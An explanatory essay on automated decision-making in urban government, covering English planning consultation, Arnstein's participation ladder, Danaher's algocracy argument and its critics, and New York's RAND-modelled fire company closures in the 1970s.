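# Automated decisions in urban planning and city government: public participation, understanding and control

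## How citizens, officials and software share public decisions

Automated decision-making in city government is the use of software to carry out, or help with, public decisions about places and the people who live in them. Cities use it to site services, watch streets, pick out residents for investigation and assess planning applications. Any software whose output makes, recommends or ranks a public decision is called an algorithmic decision system. Supporters expect faster decisions and fairer allocation. Critics argue that ordinary citizens lose their say, and that nobody, including officials, can properly understand or correct the results. To judge either view, we need to know how much say and understanding people have without software, and a small planning case in England is a useful example.

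### A house extension, from submission to appeal

A homeowner who wants to build a kitchen extension large enough to need planning permission sends drawings to the council, which acts as the local planning authority. This is a householder application, the category for extensions, conservatories, loft conversions and similar small projects. Councils decided 33,500 of these between January and March 2026, or 49% of all planning decisions in that quarter, according to the government factsheet *Planning applications in England* (2026). They granted 87% of applications across all types.

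Before deciding a planning application, the council must hold a public consultation, a formal invitation to residents to comment. The government guidance *Consultation and pre-decision matters* sets the usual minimum at 21 days. Anyone may comment, and the council cannot decide until the period ends. It may read late comments but does not have to.

The weight given to a neighbour's comment depends on its content. The decision must follow the development plan, which sets out the area's adopted land policies, unless "material considerations" justify a different decision. These are matters that bear on the use of land in the public interest. Under the companion guidance, *Determining a planning application*, the effect on the price of the house next door is not a material consideration, and local opposition is not in itself a ground for refusal. Residents' groups pass on the same advice. Beeston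 Civic Society's *Planning decisions are changing from 31 October* (2026) recommends writing about overlooking, loss of light or parking, and warns that loss of a view usually carries no weight.

A planning officer, a professional employed by the council, then assesses the proposal and writes a report recommending approval or refusal. If the decision is delegated to officers instead of going to the committee of elected members, an officer with the necessary powers signs off the report, according to *Planning application process*, a guide from the bird conservation charity RSPB. The council has eight weeks in total unless the applicant agrees to more. Officers exercise most of the discretion in the case at this stage. Courts will rule on whether something is a material consideration, but they let the decision-maker decide how much weight to give it, within the bounds of reasonableness. An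 officer can accept that the extension will darken the neighbour's kitchen and still lawfully recommend approval.

Elected members have less influence over the extension than many residents suppose. They will not normally vote on it, but they can pass on constituents' concerns, and they help shape the development plan long before this application arrives. The housing ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum* (MHCLG, 2026), which explains new national rules on who decides applications, reports that officers made 96% of planning decisions in the second quarter of 2024, up from 75% in 2000. Since 31 October 2026, the rules have required officers to decide some types of application, including ordinary house extensions. Other types can go to the committee only if they pass a gateway test. The ministry wants committees to concentrate on the proposals that matter most to an area. Eichler's *LGA urges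 earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns* (2026) reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, fears the rules will harm local democracy and has asked the government to bring its review of them forward by a year.

A council's decision notice must give full reasons when it refuses permission, but not when it grants permission, although the supporting paperwork should show how the officer reached the decision. A neighbour who objected unsuccessfully therefore has to find the officer's report to see the full reasons.

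Appeal rights are even more unequal. A refused applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national agency, and North Herts Council gives the time limit for householder cases as 12 weeks. A neighbour cannot appeal against a permission, as Planning Portal's *Planning applications* explains using the same example of an extension next door. If the applicant appeals, the council forwards the neighbour's original comments to the inspector, but the model letter that councils send to neighbours, *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* (2026), states that there is "no opportunity for you to submit comments". The inspector considers the same material as the council did because no party can add new information, as Patten (2026) explained to planning officers in *Simpler, faster planning appeals*. The neighbour can then only challenge the decision in court, which is a specialist process with time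 limits and usually requires professional advice.

### Arnstein's ladder

Planners still judge how much power citizens have by using a scale that Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the United States housing department, drew up in the 1960s. Arnstein (1969) argued in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* that citizen participation is another term for citizen power, and that it is an empty ritual without some redistribution of power. Her ladder has eight rungs, sorted into three groups.

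| Rung | Group | What residents get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full managerial power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A position from which to negotiate with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that they will count |
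| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information that flows one way |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Activities meant to "cure" the participants |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Seats on rubber-stamp committees |

A neighbour who objects to a kitchen extension is at the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which is consultation. The council must consider the objection but can still reject it.

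That is not necessarily a fault. Arnstein was writing about poor residents of American cities, who had a strong case for a share of control over the federal programmes that were remaking their neighbourhoods. By contrast, a neighbour who could veto a kitchen extension would have power over somebody else's house. The ladder measures how much power residents have, and how much they should have needs a separate argument. Arnstein herself called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerless nor the powerful form a single bloc.

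One of her examples is directly relevant to software, although it involves none. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected representatives of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white discussed where to put six small playgrounds. The plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives pointed this out, a city official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot and available property. Most of the residents could not follow it. Federal observers could see that the same money would have bought a fairer distribution, but the residents endorsed the plan. They had taken part in the meeting and been given an explanation, but they lost the argument because they could not test what the official told them.

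### Where software enters

Software can do any of five jobs in a decision like the one about the kitchen. It can gather data, for instance by reading measurements off the drawings or summarising the neighbours' comments. It can predict how much daylight the window next door will lose. It can rank the week's applications so that officers see the simplest first. It can recommend approval in a draft report, or it can make the decision itself and issue the notice with no officer involved. English planning departments have begun to use AI for some of this work.

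Software can affect a decision even in the least powerful of the five positions. If a summary of the comments leaves out the objection about daylight, the officer will never weigh it. *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes roughly between technology that informs decisions and technology that makes them. A dashboard collects figures about a city and informs the managers, who then decide. A city brain, a platform found chiefly in China that pools data from cameras, sensors and records, can settle on a traffic strategy by itself. The distinction is useful but less firm than it looks, because leaving out information can also change the outcome.

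The programs themselves work in three main ways, and each can go wrong differently.

**Fixed-rule systems** follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance for each circumstance. Cugurullo and colleagues give the example of a street light whose only function is to switch on when someone walks past. A program that rejects parking-permit applications from every address outside a zone works the same way, but with more at stake. Anyone who has the rule can check the result. Problems usually arise in cases the rule's writer did not foresee, such as that of a carer who lives outside the zone but visits every day.

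In **optimisation**, people specify a goal and the program searches for the arrangement that best meets it. They express the goal as an objective function, a quantity that the program must make as large or as small as possible. For example, a city has money for one playground on a straight road, where five blocks of flats stand at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 metres. If the objective is the smallest total distance from all five blocks, the best site is at 200 metres, with a total of 1,200 metres. If the objective is the shortest possible journey for whoever lives furthest away, the best site is at 500 metres. Nobody then has to walk more than 500 metres, but the total rises to 1,900. Both answers are correct for their objectives. Arithmetic cannot settle whether the distant block should count for more, and whoever chose the objective function decided that before the program ran.

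A machine-learning program derives its rule from past cases rather than following one that a person wrote. A city that wants to know which restaurants to inspect first could supply records of earlier inspections, with the age of each kitchen, the number of complaints, the time since the last visit and whether the inspector found a violation. The program adjusts the weight it gives each fact until its estimates fit the known results as closely as possible. It then gives every restaurant a risk score, which estimates how likely a violation is. The records cover only the restaurants that inspectors chose to visit, so if inspectors went more often to one district, its restaurants will have more violations on file and may score higher for that reason. Cugurullo and colleagues make the general point that a system may reach its decision independently and still reproduce the human decisions in its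 data.

Cities can combine learned models, optimisers and fixed rules. To plan playgrounds, for example, a city might use a learned model to forecast the number of children on each street, an optimiser to choose the sites, and a fixed rule to exclude any site beside a main road.

### The position of the human

Most public bodies that use such systems promise human oversight, meaning that a person must approve, or may override, what a system produces. These arrangements differ greatly, and the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes them with three terms from the debate over military drones. In the tax example from his paper *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), a human is *in the loop* if the software selects people for audit only when an official asks it to. A human is *on the loop* if the system sorts through data constantly and issues recommendations or even summonses unprompted, and officials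 choose whether to act on them. A human is *out of the loop* if the machine does everything.

An officer in the loop would have to sign the permission for the kitchen extension before it was granted. An officer on the loop might have two days to stop a permission that would otherwise go out automatically. Both officers have the same legal authority, but the first can stop a permission simply by not signing it, while the second must notice a problem and act in time.

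An official can sign a decision without exercising judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. A planning officer shows this bias by approving an extension because the software recommended it, even though a drawing on the desk plainly shows a blocked window.

Researchers have run experiments on whether human reviewers keep control in practice. This probably depends in part on whether reviewers can see how the software produced its output.

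### Secrecy, opacity and two claims to test

People may be unable to find out why a system treated them as it did because of secrecy or opacity. Secrecy means that the authority or its supplier withholds the reasons. Opacity means that the people affected cannot follow the reasons for a system's output even when they have all the information, as when the Providence official hid nothing but the people in the room still did not understand. Publication ends secrecy but may not reduce opacity, since a resident cannot work out the reasons from a file of several million numerical weights.

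Danaher distinguishes worries about "hiddenness", the covert collection and use of personal data, from worries about opacity, which concern people's part in political decisions. He also separates interpretable systems, which a person can explain in ordinary language, from those that rest on factors too complex for anyone to grasp. An official in or on the loop may be poorly equipped to second-guess the output of these more complex systems. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and it also depends on who is trying to understand the system. A planning officer may be baffled by a model that an engineer understands, but still understand models that would baffle a local resident.

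Danaher uses the term "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions and how far they understand them. He intends the term neutrally and does not mean that computers seize power, but he argues that the trend toward algocracy threatens the legitimacy of government. His definition combines participation and understanding, which are easier to test separately.

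The first claim is that citizens lose influence. To test it, a study needs to establish who could change the outcome before the software was introduced, who can change it afterwards, and whether anybody ever did. The earlier arrangements need careful study too, because influence may have shifted for other reasons. English councillors had handed nearly all planning decisions to officers by 2024, and regulations in October 2026 took more decisions from them. A study that assumed committees were still voting on most applications when a new planning tool arrived would attribute to the software a change that Parliament and the councils had made.

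The second claim is that citizens and officials lose understanding and the ability to correct mistakes. The test is whether a resident or an official can explain why the system produced a given result, tell when the result is wrong, and get it changed. An official may be able to do one of these but not another, for example when they spot an error in a record that only the supplier can alter. Here too, the system should be compared fairly with human officials, who also give explanations that nobody can follow and may find it hard to put in writing how much weight to give a darkened kitchen.

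Residents can understand a decision without being able to influence it, or the reverse. They may understand a published parking rule perfectly but have no way to change it. Residents who helped choose the objective for a playground program have had real influence, even if none of them could retrace the calculation used to pick the site.

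## The argument that algorithmic government loses legitimacy

Danaher argues that a government that relies on algorithms may lose legitimacy even if its decisions improve, because citizens are entitled to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Legitimacy here means the right to force decisions on people, such as a council's right to make a household demolish an unlawful extension.

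Some philosophers judge a procedure's legitimacy only by its results, and others only by how it treats people. Danaher uses both standards because each has odd implications on its own. The first could justify treating witnesses cruelly if that made verdicts more accurate, and the second could justify a respectful procedure that plainly led to bad decisions. Danaher therefore has to weigh what people lose in participation and understanding against what they gain from better decisions.

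### Estlund on rule by the knowledgeable

Danaher adapted his argument from the political philosopher David Estlund, who asked why the people who know most should not simply rule. The name for such a system is epistocracy. Danaher sets out the case for it in four steps:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by those outcomes.
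2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes are better.
3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with the knowledgeable.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more than others, but he denies that expertise gives them authority. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor is allowed to operate mainly because the patient consents, but most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Qualified views include many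 mistaken ones, but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, non-Catholics could reasonably doubt it, so its truth would not entitle Catholics to rule them. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund applies the same argument to economists and graduates. Citizens may reasonably suspect that educated people share other traits that distort their judgement.

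Knowledge still matters in Estlund's theory. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since it gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result. He models his theory on the jury trial, where a verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts and people with any qualified point of view can agree that they do.

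### From experts to algorithms

Danaher puts software in the place of the experts. Governments adopt algorithmic decision systems because they expect better decisions from them than from officials alone, which is also the reason for giving power to experts. He follows Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, in holding that epistocracy does not require a permanent ruling class. A society may favour a group for its knowledge on a few decisions, for a short time. By the same reasoning, a city can defer to an algorithm on parking permits and nothing else. Danaher's own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

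1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits the scope for active participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens legitimate decision-making.

The conclusion is that there is a threat, which leaves open whether other benefits could justify the loss.

Danaher reads Estlund as requiring that people can follow the rationale of a procedure. The example of juries suggests that this requirement is too strong. Juries in English and American criminal trials normally give no reasons, so the public cannot know why they convicted a defendant. But the public can see the evidence, the cross-examination and the general record of jury trials. An opaque program might similarly pass Estlund's test if people had good public evidence of its accuracy. However, ordinary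 citizens may be called to serve on a jury, and they have no such role in a risk model. The comparison therefore weakens the comprehension half of Danaher's first premise more than the participation half.

*Authority and Expertise* gives a reason for caution about experts that does not depend on what everyone could accept. Obeying an expert makes sense as a remedy for one's own unreliability only if the policy of obedience does not have much the same problem. For example, a council that is bad at judging flood risk may be just as bad at judging which company's flood model to trust.

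### The warehouse

Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Staff in a traditional warehouse shelve books together, by subject or alphabetically, so anyone who knows the scheme can find the right shelf. In Amazon's "chaotic storage", a program gives each item a barcode and assigns it to any shelf with room, so a novel may lie beside a saucepan. When an order arrives, a program plots the worker's route. The method is apparently much more efficient, and everyone can understand its purpose. But nobody could keep track of all the barcodes and free spaces, so workers cannot find the goods without the program.

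The warehouse example shows dependence more clearly than opacity. A worker who asks why the saucepan is on that shelf can be told that the shelf had room. Danaher accepts that the warehouse is not completely opaque, but he fears that public bodies will begin with systems about as easy to follow as this one and gradually come to rely on others that no human can follow. Dependence is also a problem in itself, because a department whose staff no longer know how to do the work without a program will find it hard to overrule the program or give it up.

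Danaher uses the example of a program that selects taxpayers for audit to consider how much people need to understand about automated decisions. He thinks they need to know more than that the program looks for likely tax evaders. In his view, respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they can examine and criticise the factors behind the selection, although they need not follow every calculation.

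### Why understandable systems are hard to secure

Governments could in principle insist on systems that people can examine in this way. Danaher gives three reasons why this would be exceptionally difficult.

Secrecy law is one reason algorithms stay opaque. Suppliers claim trade secrets, and agencies say that disclosure would help people to cheat. Governments could change these laws, but powerful interests benefit from them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers can use both claims to hide bias or poor work. Decision-makers can publish error rates, and how they differ between social groups, without helping cheats or competitors. Under the paper's proposal, a large disparity would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker would have to rebut.

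Machine learning is another obstacle, because programmers often cannot tell exactly why a program produced a particular output. Pamuk (2025) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that even a correct list of the factors may not help much, because they may make no intuitive sense. Parents might learn that a model rated their child high-risk because of their postcode and shopping habits, and still not see why either should count.

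Programmers also build new software on older code that other teams wrote. The output depends on all of that code, so a person who understands one component may not understand the result. Outsourcing makes this worse. *The contractual vacuum*, a study of how public bodies buy AI, finds that suppliers can end up holding the facts needed to judge whether a decision was lawful, while the authority remains formally responsible for it.

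### The case against resistance

Danaher discusses the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who urges people to sabotage such systems to defend democracy. He doubts that this is practical, because monitoring devices are now so common that people stop noticing what governments could do with the data. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) likewise describes AI changing American government gradually, largely without public notice or consent.

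Danaher's more important objection is that resistance would sacrifice real benefits. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and their staff may miss connections between sets of financial records. A program can search all the records and recommend audits, and the extra revenue pays for public services. He also points out that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields.

Software may also be fairer than human officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated profiling can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of officials with implicit biases. He suggests that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can write their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce them. If they succeed, keeping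 a human procedure for the sake of participation will do the most harm to the people whom officials treat worst.

### Four ways to keep people involved

Danaher examines four proposals for keeping citizens involved without giving up these systems, and finds that none is enough alone.

Danaher argues that human review fails if the system is not interpretable, because even a diligent reviewer cannot follow it. If the law allowed only systems that experts could follow, citizens and judges would have to rely on those experts, and rule by algorithm (algocracy) would give way to rule by experts (epistocracy).

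**Cognitive enhancement** would use drugs or implants to improve people's reasoning, an idea Danaher had defended in an earlier paper. Modest enhancement might bring more people up to the level of today's experts, but it would not let anyone follow a model built from billions of data points. Danaher sees more hope in combining it with human review. The law would restrict governments to systems that the ablest humans can understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to that level. But the technology may arrive too late or reach only the rich, and everyone would still need to be taught about the systems.

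In "sousveillance", citizens record officials just as officials monitor citizens. The engineer Steve Mann argues that these recordings give people evidence when an institution treats them unfairly. A recording might prove that an official ignored a document, but it cannot show why a model gave a household a high risk score.

**Personal AI assistants** would help each citizen understand the programs that affect them. Danaher objects that governments and large companies hold the big datasets, and that most people would depend on somebody else to build their assistant. He also doubts that using an assistant amounts to understanding those programs. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too readily. A person who uses a calculator gets the answer without consciously following the steps. Danaher also considers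 merging human minds with computers, but regards this as speculative, and it might dissolve the individual moral agent whose participation the argument is meant to protect.

### Do language-model assistants change the verdict?

The philosopher Chomanski argued in 2022 that most citizens have little reason to study government algorithms, since learning about them takes a lot of effort and one person's participation rarely changes the outcome. The people most affected are often the least able to make that effort. A resident with a phone can now ask a language-model assistant to explain a planning policy in plain terms, interpret published code or draft an objection, and get a response in minutes. This makes it much easier to become informed, but it does not make the council more likely to act on what the resident writes.

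An assistant without access to the model and the household's record also cannot explain why the model selected that household for investigation. It can describe how such models usually work, but it can only guess at the reason, and the resident may not be able to tell whether the guess is a good one.

People who use personalized AI advisers would also still depend on the developers. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's worry that such advisers could "manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power". Lang replies that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers follow it. Most users could not check whether developers had done so, so someone else would have to. Kingsmith (2026), in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, argues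 that generative AI constructs the informational environment in which citizens act. If so, citizens may end up relying on one opaque system to explain another.

Danaher's conclusion therefore needs revising for published rules and objective functions, which an assistant can help people understand. It still holds for secret records and for models that even their developers cannot interpret.

### Are human officials any easier to understand?

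An obvious reply to Danaher is that government by experts is already opaque to most people. He agrees, but regards this as a compromise we should overcome if we can. He also fears that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

Chomanski takes this point further with research on judges, whose stated reasons were an unreliable guide to what had influenced their sentences. In bail hearings, judges cited a complex set of considerations but in practice followed the prosecutors' recommendations. It would therefore be unfair to compare real software with an ideal official who knows and reports their own reasons. This seriously weakens the claim that automation reduces comprehension, at least where officials' explanations were already poor.

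However, officials can also resist instructions, even if nobody understands how those officials reach their decisions. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government institutions as places where officials with different judgements argue over decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. If a council gave fifty officers an unjust instruction, some might object, delay or leak it, whereas a program would apply it to every case at once. But biased officials can use the same freedom to obstruct a fair policy.

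### Would a general explanation be enough?

People may need to understand a system's aims and effects more than its workings. Pamuk defends a version of this view and criticises two other kinds of explanation. The first tells people what they would have to change to get a different result. Parents might learn that they could keep their child by giving up alcohol or moving house, which would help them but also give the state more power over how they live. The second discloses technical details, which mostly empowers the experts who can interpret them.

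Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system in public: what they set it to optimise, how they trained it, and who gains and loses. Her example is the algorithm the UK government used to predict A-level grades after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. These school-leaving grades decide many university places. The algorithm used fixed rules rather than machine learning and relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades cut the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve the past distribution of grades. This explanation let the public connect the harm to choices particular people had made. Protests followed, and two of the most senior education officials left their posts.

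Pamuk asks for much more than the bare statement of purpose that Danaher rejected. If her kind of justification is enough, even a machine-learning system can meet the comprehension requirement. It is probably enough for a public debate about whether to use the system at all, but a parent whose file contains somebody else's criminal record also needs an explanation of the individual case. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can challenge decisions better when they understand why a decision is correct than when they can inspect the algorithm's inner workings. Such a justification would help the parent only if it cited the facts it relied on, which would expose the false record.

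### Does opacity matter in itself?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. A program that times traffic lights by a method nobody can follow may violate no one's rights. But if a welfare office stops a payment and cannot say why, the claimant has no fair chance to contest the decision. Danaher's premises count against both systems, while Volkov's account counts only against the welfare office's.

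*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes the opposite view, that opacity is itself a legitimacy defect. It argues that people must be able to recognise power over them as rightfully exercised, and that they cannot if an authority is unable to explain, in terms they can follow, how the relevant facts and rules led to an outcome. The two positions agree about the welfare office, but Volkov's is more plausible for the traffic lights. Drivers need to know that the junction is safe and that no district waits unfairly long, but they hardly need the reason for each green light.

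Volkov also raises a difficulty for critics of algocracy. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have obligations as human rulers do, so the usual standards of legitimacy may apply less strongly to them. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) suggests an answer for ordinary public bodies. It gives software no moral status and keeps every human official answerable to elected politicians. A welfare office then owes claimants reasons for its decisions, whichever tool it used. This answer works for cities because a department had its duties before it bought the software. It would not settle Volkov's harder case, a political system in which an algorithm oversees the government itself.

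### What evidence would bear on the second premise

Danaher uses the warehouse example and general reasoning to argue that algorithms limit participation and comprehension. Whether they do so in practice is an empirical question that recent studies only partly answer.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the Canadian government's published assessment of a system that sorts visa applications by risk level with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, but applicants could not see how officials reached decisions, so they pooled their experiences to work out the logic. This is good evidence that disclosure can fail to produce understanding. It does not show that applicants understood decisions better before the government introduced the software, since people also swap theories about human visa officers.

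*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined official documents from three American cases, including a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It found that agencies turned residents' contributions into meeting counts and coded feedback, which they could process without giving up any authority. The paper says a partial exception in Oakland does not falsify its structural argument, so it is unclear what evidence would. Arnstein had already described empty consultation in 1969, so software need not be the cause.

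Surveys of whether people feel that a process is legitimate cannot settle whether it is. In the experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), one group of participants trusted the process mainly because they could see how others had voted. This finding is useful to anyone designing a public process, but people can trust a procedure over which they have no real influence.

A stronger test would use a program that a city introduces in some districts before others. Researchers could record how often comments and appeals change decisions in each district. They could also give residents and officials test files with deliberate errors and see who can find the errors and get them corrected. Danaher's premise would gain support if people did worse in the districts with the program, and worse still as officials relied on it more. It would lose support if they did equally well or better,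 perhaps because publishing the program's objective gave residents something specific to challenge. The study would need to run for years, because officials who can easily question a program when it is new may later be unable to work without it.

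## New York's fire company closures in the 1970s

In November 1972, New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, partly on the advice of mathematical models. A fire company is a crew with its own vehicle, usually an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck. More cuts followed while fires were destroying large parts of the South Bronx and other poor districts, and people still argue about how much the models were to blame. The case is a good test of Danaher's argument because a resident could check the main formula with a calculator, so the decisions should have been easy to challenge if opacity were the only obstacle.

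### The fire project

Alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources barely grew. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or almost once an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's administration turned to RAND, a research organisation that had worked mainly for the US military, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Its fire project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives a sympathetic history of the project, and Peter Kolesar was one of its researchers.

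The team went to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records. They also built a computer simulation of the department, because testing changes on real streets would have been expensive or dangerous.

In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as the overworked Engine 82. A year later Engine 82 was still the busiest in the city, and Engine 85 was second. The simulation traced this to the dispatch rules, which sent three engines and two ladder trucks to every alarm if they were available. At busy times they often were not, so the new engine mostly filled the gap, going as an unneeded second or third engine to rubbish fires and false alarms. *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, Wolfe's rebuttal of a book on the fires by the journalist Joe Flood, quotes this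 explanation from a project report. Wolfe belongs to the family of John O'Hagan, the fire chief who worked with RAND. Flood argues that the extra companies also fought real fires and relieved their neighbours. The department adopted "adaptive response", sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were likely to be minor.

### The square-root rule

Kolesar wondered whether a general law could show how many companies a district needed. Edward Blum, the project's leader, replied at once that the distance to a fire falls with the square root of the number of companies. It took months to develop and test the idea. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed it with theoretical models, simulations and measurements. The rule is:

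average distance ≈ k√(A/n)

Here A is the district's area, n is the number of companies free to respond, and k is a constant that depends on the street layout and the spread of firehouses. Each free company covers an area of A/n on average, and the width of that area grows with its square root, so a city needs four times as many free companies to halve the average distance.

In a district with 16 fire companies, none of them busy, closing one multiplies the average distance by √(16/15), an increase of about 3%. If fires keep eight of the 16 busy, the closure leaves seven free instead of eight. That multiplies the distance by √(8/7), an increase of about 7%, or roughly twice as much. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* accounts for this by estimating the number of busy companies as the alarm rate multiplied by the total company time each alarm takes. For example, four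 alarms an hour that each take two company-hours keep eight companies busy.

The team also needed to convert distance into travel time. In their model, a fire engine spends a short trip speeding up and slowing down, and covers most of a long trip at a constant cruising speed. With acceleration a and cruising speed v, a short trip of distance D takes 2√(D/a), and a long one takes v/a + D/v.

### Why closures fell where response was fast

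O'Hagan, by then fire commissioner, described the selection method in an affidavit quoted in the federal court decision *Towns v. Beame* (1974). The department identified seven types of fire hazard in 21 regions. It then used a RAND model to find areas where the average response time was unusually low compared with similar areas. Within those areas, it calculated how closures would affect distance, response time and workload, and then chose which companies to close.

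The researchers thought this improved the balance between regions. Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes their reasoning that a favoured area could lose a company and still have response times "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard".

As a hypothetical example, two districts in the same hazard class each cover four square miles, and k is 1 for both. The busy district has 16 companies, and fires occupy an average of six. The quiet district has four companies, all free.

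| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance now | 0.63 miles | 1.00 mile |
| Average distance after losing one company | 0.67 miles | 1.15 miles |
| Fires per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extra distance to all fires in a year | 34 miles | 15 miles |

A department that wants equal response times will close a company in the busy district, while one that wants the shortest total distance to all fires will close a company in the quiet district. Both aims are defensible, because people in the quiet district already wait longer when their homes catch fire, but people in the busy district have fires far more often.

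The project's researchers understood this conflict. Green and Kolesar describe a model by their colleague Kenneth Rider that let managers choose how to weigh the citywide average against equality between regions. Somebody still had to make that choice, as Boston later found when it used an optimiser to draw up its school timetable.

Thomson explains why closures based on response-time targets tend to fall on the districts with the most fires. When a city has money, it puts new companies where fires are frequent, which shortens response times there. When money runs out, the short times make those companies look expendable. Thomson mapped 26 closures that New York made in 2003 or proposed in 2011, and found that 21 were in or beside the areas with the most fires and medical calls. The RAND institute had closed decades earlier, which suggests that the pattern came more from the choice of target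 than from any mistake in the 1970s calculations.

### What the models decided

New York did not use a model to decide how much to cut. The first closures came in 1972, when budgets were tightening and alarms had fallen slightly. By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office explicitly asked for more closures. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 fire company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

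Accounts differ on how much the models determined which companies the city closed. The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, write in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, that RAND's allocation model was the sole basis for the cuts of 1972 and 1974. Wolfe replies that RAND was not present when the department made its decisions. In its summary of *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), RAND says only that recent changes "were based partially on this analysis". O'Hagan's affidavit supports an account between these two, in which the model narrowed the search and officers made the final selection. From 1975, a second model also compared individual firehouses by estimating travel times after each possible closure.

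Officers could overrule the models' results. A passage by Flood, quoted in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, describes senior chiefs taking companies off the closure list because they were near a large hospital or natural gas tanks, or had good access to a highway. This human oversight was useful because the models left out such facts.

Politics also ruled out alternatives to closing companies. The researchers had noticed that the same number of companies were on duty at all hours, although fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. They devised several ways to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union defeated them all, leaving closures as one of the remaining ways to save money.

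Flood also claims that well-connected neighbourhoods kept their firehouses. Wolfe counters that the city closed Engine 267 in Queens on schedule although a state assemblyman had objected. Wallace and Wallace claim more narrowly that the companies the city later reopened were mostly in racially integrated areas with the political influence to fight back. Politicians could stop a closure plan. Swersey, in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, recounts that analysts in Trenton, New Jersey, found a way to cut companies and improve protection, but the mayor abandoned it in an election year.

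New York's decisions about fire cover were also political before the city used models. In 1968, shortly before the cuts began, the fire unions used a workload arbitration to make the city open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods, according to Wallace and Wallace. The city's loss of income probably weakened this kind of union influence as much as the models did.

Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and colleagues (1975), who supported the project, report in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* that the changes of November 1972 saved over $5 million a year, ten times the project's annual cost. They also report that the changes reduced workloads and spread companies more equitably. Calling the new distribution equitable assumes that response time is what the city should share out fairly.

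### The quarrel over the data

Wallace and Wallace object that the researchers measured response times instead of deaths, injuries and burned homes. The team assumed that faster responses would save lives and property, but admitted that they did not know how much. In an undated memo from about 1972, the researcher Edward Ignall proposed comparing property damage with response distance, and listed the difficulties, such as fires that burned for a long time before anyone noticed them. The memo is evidence that the team had not yet worked out how much faster responses reduced losses when the closures began. It is weaker evidence that the team knew its work was unethical, which Wallace and Wallace take it to prove.

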